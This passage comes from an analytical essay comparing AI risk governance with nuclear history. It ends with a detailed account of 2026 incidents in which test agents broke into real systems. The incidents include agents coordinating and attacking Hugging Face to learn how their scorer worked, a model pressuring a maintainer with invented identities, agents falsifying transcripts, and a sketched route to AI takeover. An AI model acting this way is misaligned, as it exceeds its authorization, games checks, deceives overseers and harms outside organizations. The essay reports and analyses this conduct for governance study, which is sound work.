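AI's function is also more closely related to its alleged danger than a refrigerant's is. Developers are trying to improve the same skills that worry people. A system that is better at finding flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. This overlap is a strong reason to take misuse seriously, because criminals already exist. It is weaker support for the fear of losing control, which also requires a reason to expect that a system would use its skills against the people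 who run it.

Another inference is that AI lacks a restraint nuclear weapons had from the start. Everyone knew the bomb was built to destroy, so governments kept it under tight control, leaders dreaded using it, and a taboo could form around it. A program that helps children with homework is unlikely to inspire that dread, even if later versions are dangerous.

The bomb's known purpose restrained its use much more than its production. The superpowers still accumulated tens of thousands of warheads, because a deterrent has to be destructive. Governments have also restricted products that nobody regarded as weapons. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production, and manufacturers were able to develop substitutes. Limiting fossil fuels has been much harder, because doing without them costs far more. These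 cases suggest that governments can restrict a technology that wasn't built to destroy if its harm has been measured and there is an affordable alternative. Nobody has measured a risk of ruin from AI, and the benefits of doing without it would have to outweigh a large economic loss.

Purpose also affects which rules make sense. A state can own a bomb for decades without exploding it, so it gives up little by accepting a rule against use. A rule against using AI would defeat the reason for building it, so governments have to restrict particular uses, as Patel proposes, or development, as Soares does. Patel's rule can be applied to a person who uses AI to launch a cyberattack, but it doesn't help when a system does harm nobody asked for. His history also leaves out an important part of nuclear policy, the control of fissile material production.

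Because AI is not built to destroy, people weighing a precaution against its burdens have reason to start with a lower estimate of the chance of ruin and raise it if evidence of danger accumulates. But the lack of a destructive purpose also tends to make precautions less effective and more burdensome. People could therefore have a weaker case for acting early and still have more trouble if the danger turned out to be real.

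### Benefits and builders

South Africa could dismantle its nuclear bombs without closing hospitals or banks. If AI becomes as widespread as Patel expects, giving it up would mean losing medicines, income and services that people rely on. AI's economic benefits therefore make precaution harder to justify and adoption harder to reverse.

AI's effect on the chance of ruin is mixed. AI that helps researchers develop vaccines might reduce the risk from a pandemic. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control of AI without any sudden failure. A company that lets AI manage its work gets ahead, so its competitors do the same. People gradually lose the skills to take the work back, and switching off the systems would cut off their own livelihoods. Each decision could be sensible for the company that makes it.

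Commercial use has one safety advantage, which is that millions of customers can find faults the developers missed. Nuclear command systems, by contrast, have never had to operate in a nuclear war between two armed states. But customers can only reveal failures that first appear on a small scale, so they would be little help with one that appeared only when a system was capable enough to cause a disaster.

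Private companies do most AI research, whereas states developed and tightly controlled nuclear weapons. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw this as a basic difference and noted that no international mechanism governed AI. Within one country, private development might make precaution easier, because a government has less conflict of interest in inspecting a company than in inspecting its own weapons programme. That advantage shrinks if the government also wants AI for its armed forces. The Trump administration has repeatedly called AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*.

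Patel fears that any regulator would have too much power. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that an administration could apply them to a model that criticized its tariffs. He thinks competition offers better protection, and expects several companies to remain close enough that none could dominate the rest. He concedes that if only one organization could build such powerful systems, it would be unacceptable for it to be a private company.

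But the competition that protects people from a monopoly may increase the risk of an accident. Suppose that each developer has an independent 1% yearly chance of causing an irreversible disaster. With Anthropic and the half a dozen competitors that Patel mentions, the yearly chance of at least one such disaster is about 7%. The actual risks are unknown and would not be independent, since companies copy one another's methods. Still, adding competitors improves safety only if they make one another more careful, and a race for customers could easily make them less careful.

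### Chips, code and inspectors

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could control advanced AI chips in a similar way. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An article in Persuasion argues that this supply chain is narrow enough for governments to monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence.

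Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. China may also learn to make comparable chips itself, and better algorithms can improve performance without better hardware.

They exaggerate the contrast with uranium, however, when they say that nuclear technology depends on geographically concentrated raw materials. Many countries have uranium ore. Enriching it is the harder step, and an enrichment plant, like an advanced chip factory, requires equipment and experience that few countries have. Nuclear controls also delayed determined governments more often than they stopped them. Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite the controls.

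A larger difference is how easily the first working system can be copied. Every additional bomb needs more fissile material, even if its builder already has a design. A trained AI model is largely a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run it with enough chips. Weights can be stolen, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. This makes misuse more likely and late precautions much less effective than early ones. Controlling the inputs, for example, might work reasonably well before a dangerous model exists but poorly after its weights have spread.

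AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency can measure nuclear material and check whether any is missing. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Countries can agree not to enrich uranium and still use nuclear power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that AI has no such boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

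Large data centres are easy to find and to photograph from satellites, but the photographs don't show what the chips inside are computing. Satellites also can't detect a researcher's discovery of a more efficient algorithm. Agreements to limit the number of chips may therefore be easier to verify than agreements to limit what people do with them. Poor verification also increases the danger, because a government that suspects a rival of secret work has a reason to speed up its own.

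### If bombs had been easy to make

Nuclear history might have gone differently if fissile material had not been scarce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He could try to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, but explaining why would spread the secret. A government could close university physics departments, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

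Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons could be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. In his optimistic version, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate these materials and keep everybody under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another bomb. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

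His argument doesn't assume that many people want mass destruction. If n groups can carry out an attack, and each has an independent chance f of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10,000 groups were capable of an attack and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out in a given year, there would be one attack a year on average, and the chance of at least one in any year would be about 63%. Deterrence would be of limited use, because some attackers might be willing to die and others might be impossible to trace.

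The harm each attack can do also matters. Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilization to be devastated within a few years. With the invented figures above, the chance of at least one release within three years is 95%.

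Bostrom counts any event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Civilization could recover from either, so a world that is vulnerable in his sense does not necessarily face ruin.

AI doesn't fit Bostrom's case of an easily made weapon of mass destruction very well, because building the most capable systems requires enormous numbers of scarce chips. But AI may be hard to make the first time and much easier afterwards. Patel estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. If so, a capability that cost $1 billion would cost $1 million three years later. The price of fissile material has never fallen nearly that fast. Falling prices would bring AI closer to Bostrom's case only if the cheap system enabled its users to cause mass death. They might still need a laboratory, materials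 and practical skill, and defenders would have cheaper AI as well.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether any future invention would make devastation extremely likely. The remedies he considers, more effective global government and preventive policing, could do great harm if the danger was not real. AI would make such policing cheaper. Patel calculates that AI could process a frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, and expects the cost to fall quickly.

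Bostrom writes that nuclear history could have been worse if one side had been able to track the other's missile submarines. That side might have hoped to destroy the whole opposing arsenal in a first strike, and fear of such a strike could have started a war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that advanced AI might make it possible to locate submarines and mobile launchers. AI could therefore raise the chance of nuclear war even if it stayed under human control, by weakening each side's confidence that it could retaliate.

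### Decisions and mechanisms

Nuclear war usually depends on people making a series of decisions, which gave Arkhipov and Petrov time to doubt what they were seeing. Criminals and governments that misuse AI also have to make decisions, and others can refuse to help them. A loss of control might need no such decision. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could happen as people gradually hand over authority, or by accident if AI systems take over AI research and build new systems faster than people can make them safe. Losing control this way would remove a safeguard that worked in the nuclear case, making ruin more likely if the other steps in the argument are sound.

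An AI that people could not control would in that respect resemble Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine more than a real bomb. The officers who heard about the machine rejected it, but its purpose was obvious. No one will offer a government an AI system described as a doomsday machine, and its builders may sincerely believe they can control it.

Patel is more worried about AI that obeys every order. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies within 20 years, and such a workforce might include no one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a 1983 missile warning as a false alarm. He would like AI systems to have a robust moral sense of their own, but admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". An AI that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one, so safeguards against commanders who misuse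 AI may conflict with safeguards against AI that misbehaves.

Nuclear physicists also had the advantage of understanding the mechanism they were using, so they could calculate whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, so it may reflect his memory more than any formal rule. With today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 24,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance would mean 800 million.

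Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's careful calculations had given a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would settle the question. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments in an AI race could accept a risk above 10% for a similar reason.

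Nobody knows how to do the calculation for AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models, according to Persuasion. The number is only a rough impression, but this ignorance makes dangerous faults harder to find and to guard against. Engineers cannot build the equivalent of a nuclear weapon's strong link if they don't know which path to block.

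Ignorance also counts against confident predictions of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can choose the drives that training will produce, yet they expect the result to be fatal by default. They can answer that we can predict a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which one will win. If very few possible drives are safe for humans, an unknown set of drives is probably unsafe. But a lottery draws at random, while developers train systems to behave helpfully and reject many that do not. Their case depends on whether that good behaviour would last once a system had the power to escape correction. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, also treats crucial parts of the argument as unresolved.

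The first nuclear test, in July 1945, and the destruction of Hiroshima three weeks later ended any dispute about whether the bomb worked. AI has been involved in security incidents but has not caused destruction on that scale. That record is a reason to estimate the danger as lower, though a weak one if the alleged danger comes only from more capable systems. The lack of a demonstration also makes governments less willing to accept burdensome limits. But they cannot safely wait for a demonstration if the event they fear is ruin, because nobody would recover to learn from it.

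Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that most improvements in AI will not transform a country's position as its first nuclear bomb does. Gradual progress may produce smaller disasters that persuade people to act in time, but there may be no clear point at which a government should stop. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be an exception, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If a jump to superintelligence is possible, experience with weaker systems could leave people badly prepared for it.

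### What researchers use the comparison for

An analogy can be useful even when two technologies are very different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz accepts that the differences often prevent governments from copying nuclear policies, but finds that many researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity.

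Some researchers use nuclear theory to describe AI competition more precisely. Hatz cites Stafford and colleagues, who modeled a combined arms race and patent race. In their model, investing in safety could increase the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Others look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that an AI developer should not postpone safety research in the hope of keeping a long lead, because important ideas would leak and rivals would soon catch up.

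Researchers also use the period after Hiroshima to show that governments can consider radical proposals. The Baruch Plan failed, but its history makes it harder to claim that no government would ever discuss international control of AI. Hatz reports a less hopeful lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the bomb's spread. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they have similar views of what would make it stable.

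Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison but weaker evidence that it leads them to better policies. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so writers who found the comparison useless were unlikely to qualify. She also could not test whether researchers would have learned more from aviation or biological weapons. She acknowledges that one historical case is a thin basis for general rules, and she reports several limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips emit no radiation that detectors could find, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

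Researchers who have studied nuclear cooperation disagree about how serious the obstacles to cooperation are. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, suggests that verification of AI agreements could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI company faces a similar problem if it can't explain how it made a model safer without also helping a competitor build a more capable one.

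## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 resemble nuclear close calls

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and other organizations soon disclosed their own incidents. The questions that help judge a nuclear close call also apply to these cases: what failed, what stopped it, how many steps remained before a catastrophe, and who can check the account.

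### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, and the tests ran without the safeguards on its public products.

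*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden data without solving the task, but they wrote that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Investigators infer these aims from what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reveal everything that caused the behaviour.

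The isolation had failed by late May, when one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day its timeline gives for the repair. By comparison, NORAD's first repair of June 1980 lasted three days. OpenAI had automated monitors that read what its models write as they reason, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

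It is less clear what stopped the attack. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that considers loss of control to AI the world's most pressing problem, reports that most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July and that nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computer clusters, and OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI resembles the one of Pelopidas's two drivers who avoided the cliff by luck, when the skidding car hit a rock.

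### Three other cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). BTW Media reports that four runs of one model reached a company's credentials and production data. Another model published a malicious software package, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into an application and later stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts also covered a January case that nobody had found until August.

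The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test in which it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it.

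Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

Less is known about an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government system than about the other incidents. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) identifies the system as Medicare's statistics reporting service. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. A statistics service is a less alarming target than patient records, but there is too little evidence to judge how far the agent could have gone.

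| Incident | What failed | What stopped it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation of the agents, and monitoring | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest | Three researchers for six days, within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three cases | A test environment with an open internet connection | One model stopped; Anthropic noticed only in a later review | METR, for eight weeks, with wide access |
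| AISI's test | Open internet access without live monitoring | A maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs within an hour of an alert | METR review planned |
| Medicare service | Unclear | Unclear | Australian forensic investigation |

The written record of the Hugging Face attack is far richer than anything historians have about B-59. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. But the agents had tampered with some of this evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

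OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it withheld some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's remedies. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the American transport safety board has after an air crash.

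### The case for alarm

The faulty chip of 1980 put wrong numbers on a screen, but people would have had to take every further step toward war. At Hugging Face, the agents themselves divided up the work, continued for days and found a new way out after OpenAI's repair. Replacing a bad chip removes the fault, but a system that searches for openings may find another after one is closed.

Several nuclear incidents ended safely because one person held back. On the submarine B-59, by Ketov's account, a colleague talked the captain down. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to take part in the attack and wrote that it was unethical, but this made little difference, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. At Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead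 with a six-minute deadline. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, so they offered much less independent judgment than 700 people would have.

Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her account includes several steps that have not happened. Agents would have to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, compromise the systems meant to detect it, and draw later, more capable models into it. The company would then have to hand over so much work that the operation came to control the company. Governments and armed forces would also have to come to depend on the same systems. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within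 six months.

The agents could have been more than halfway to takeover and still have had a less than even chance of achieving it. If five steps remain and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of takeover is about 0.2%. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 17%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures, and the steps affect one another, since agents that had compromised the monitoring would find the rest easier. Cotra's comparison is mainly about how much worse the behaviour had become in half a year, so it is more useful as a warning about later models than as a measure of how close the July agents came to taking over.

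### The case for calm

On the milder reading, these were badly configured tests that did limited harm. All four cases arose during training or testing, and in at least three the testers had asked the agents to attack software. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The security company Recorded Future argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the agents' abilities are less worrying than the operator's failure to watch them.

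This reading fits Anthropic's cases best, because the company had told its models that they were in a simulation. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. The faulty set-up also explains only part of the behaviour at AISI, where some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. However, AISI could not tell how far these agents were treating their targets as fictional.

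Calling an incident a test error is only partly reassuring. NORAD's false attack warning of 1979 was a test error, and similar ones followed within months. Test errors with AI are also recurring. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the group's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Developers also usually test a powerful model before releasing it, so a dangerous ability may well appear first in a test.

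The milder reading is right about the scale of the harm. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and took full control of one server. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when the company first described the breach, it had seen no sign of tampering with its public models. If the agents had broken into a hospital instead, people might have died, but civilization would not have been at risk.

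### Disclosure and reform

Secrecy delayed the lessons from many nuclear incidents. The inquiry into Able Archer finished in 1990 but became public only in 2015. The first bomb with strong and weak links entered service 16 years after the Goldsboro accident. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 soon reached the press, which probably helped speed up the response. The Senate's report came four months after the second set of alarms, and NORAD got the separate test facility that its superiors had once refused to fund.

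The AI companies have been much quicker to disclose incidents than the nuclear states were. OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI published a technical report about six weeks after the attack. It paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the report appeared. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from beyond the period of its incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with METR.

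Many of the disclosures give little detail, however. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The median leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the typical delay may be longer. Some of the delay comes from not knowing that an incident has happened, as with Anthropic's case from January.

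Outsiders still depend largely on the companies' cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Over 100 companies signed a pledge on defence against AI-driven attacks, but 80,000 Hours notes that it contains no binding commitments. Members of Congress have demanded logs from OpenAI, and one called its first reply "insufficient".

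Acting on a false alarm is much less dangerous for an AI developer than for a missile force. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, whereas a mistaken launch on warning could have started a war. Developers can therefore use much more sensitive alarms, as long as people can still switch the system off and companies accept the delays.

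### What an AI close call would be

A nuclear close call could have led to an explosion or a war with weapons that already existed. The AI equivalent would be an incident that could have led to mass death or a permanent loss of human control through abilities and access the systems already had. B-59 carried a working nuclear torpedo that its crew could have fired. Cotra's route to takeover, however, depends on more capable models and on companies and governments handing far more of their work to AI. The July attack was therefore a serious accident and a warning, but there is no good evidence that it was a close call in this sense.

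AISI's worst case had a narrower margin but less at stake. The malicious code may have needed only one maintainer's approval to enter public software, much as one switch prevented an explosion at Goldsboro. AISI thought that in several cases the margin depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

An AI incident would resemble a nuclear close call if agents had copied themselves to computers that their developer could not find or shut down, could have used those computers to gain lasting control, and failed only because of an unrelated fault. So would an incident in which an agent running a laboratory had made a pathogen that could kill millions, and a technician happened to notice it before its release.

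Investigators could measure how close such a case came to escalating better than historians can for 1962, because a model's decision can be rerun and Savitsky's on the tower cannot. A developer can restart the model at the same point in a sealed copy of the network and count how often it takes the next step, although it might behave differently if it detects the test. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.
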